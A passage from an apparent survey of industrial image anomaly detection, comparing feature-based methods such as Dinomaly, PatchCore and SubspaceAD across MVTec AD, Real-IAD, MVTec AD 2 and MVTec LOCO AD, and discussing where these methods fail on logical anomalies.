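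Two reconstruction methods offer the closest to a fair comparison for the earlier move from pixels to features. The pixel autoencoder tested by Rippel and colleagues reached 81.8%, and Dinomaly without its four additions reached 98.4%. Their networks also differ in size and type, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the features, but it is far larger than any difference among the leading feature-based methods. The features still need a suitable model, as the poor results of the support vector machine showed.

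Small differences in score on MVTec AD now mean little. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* explains that the reported score is an average over categories, some of which are tiny. The toothbrush test set has 12 defect-free images and 30 defective ones. If a detector scores one defect-free toothbrush above all the defective ones, the AUROC for that category falls by 8.3 points and the overall mean by 0.56. A single image can therefore change the mean by more than the gap between AnomalyDINO and SubspaceAD.

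### Harder datasets and defects made of normal parts

Detectors score lower on Real-IAD, which has 30 kinds of object photographed from five angles. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.3% for one Dinomaly model covering all the objects and 92.0% with a separate model for each kind, compared with 89.4% for PatchCore. Locating the defects is harder still. Dinomaly's pixel AUROC is 98.8%, but its average precision, which accounts for how rare defective pixels are, is only 42.8%.

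MVTec AD 2, from 2025, has eight scenarios designed to be difficult. *SuperAD* (2025) lists transparent vials, reflective sheet metal, overlapping walnuts and fabrics whose normal appearance varies widely. It reports that mainstream methods score below 30% on two scenarios, Can and Rice. An AUROC that low would mean that the detector usually ranked normal samples as more anomalous than defective ones, so the figure presumably comes from a stricter measure and is not comparable with the 99% scores above.

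A subspace fitted to a few images can also work poorly for products that vary a lot. When fitted to one image, SubspaceAD has an AUROC of only 80.4% on one of VisA's macaroni categories. Lendering and colleagues attribute this to variation among the defect-free items and to harmless shadows or debris in the background, both of which leave residuals as defects do.

Normal parts in the wrong arrangement are a different problem, because every patch of the image may look normal. MVTec LOCO AD, a dataset of 3,644 images, separates structural anomalies, such as scratches and dents, from logical ones. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) describes logical anomalies as violations of a rule, such as a missing or misplaced object. When a transistor is missing from its board, for example, the image shows bare circuit board in its place, which SubspaceAD may classify as normal background. SubspaceAD also fails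 on cables whose wires are swapped.

A vision transformer's features for a patch contain some information about the patch's surroundings, which may be why SubspaceAD still classifies whole transistor images well, with an AUROC of 96.6% from one training image. It is much worse at locating the defects, scoring 68.9% on a measure of overlap with the marked regions, compared with an average of 94.5% over all categories.

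A method that fits a separate model to each image position, such as PaDiM, should be better at detecting a normal patch in the wrong place, if every product is in the same position. It still cannot directly check a rule that connects distant parts of the image, such as that two compartments must hold the same number of screws.
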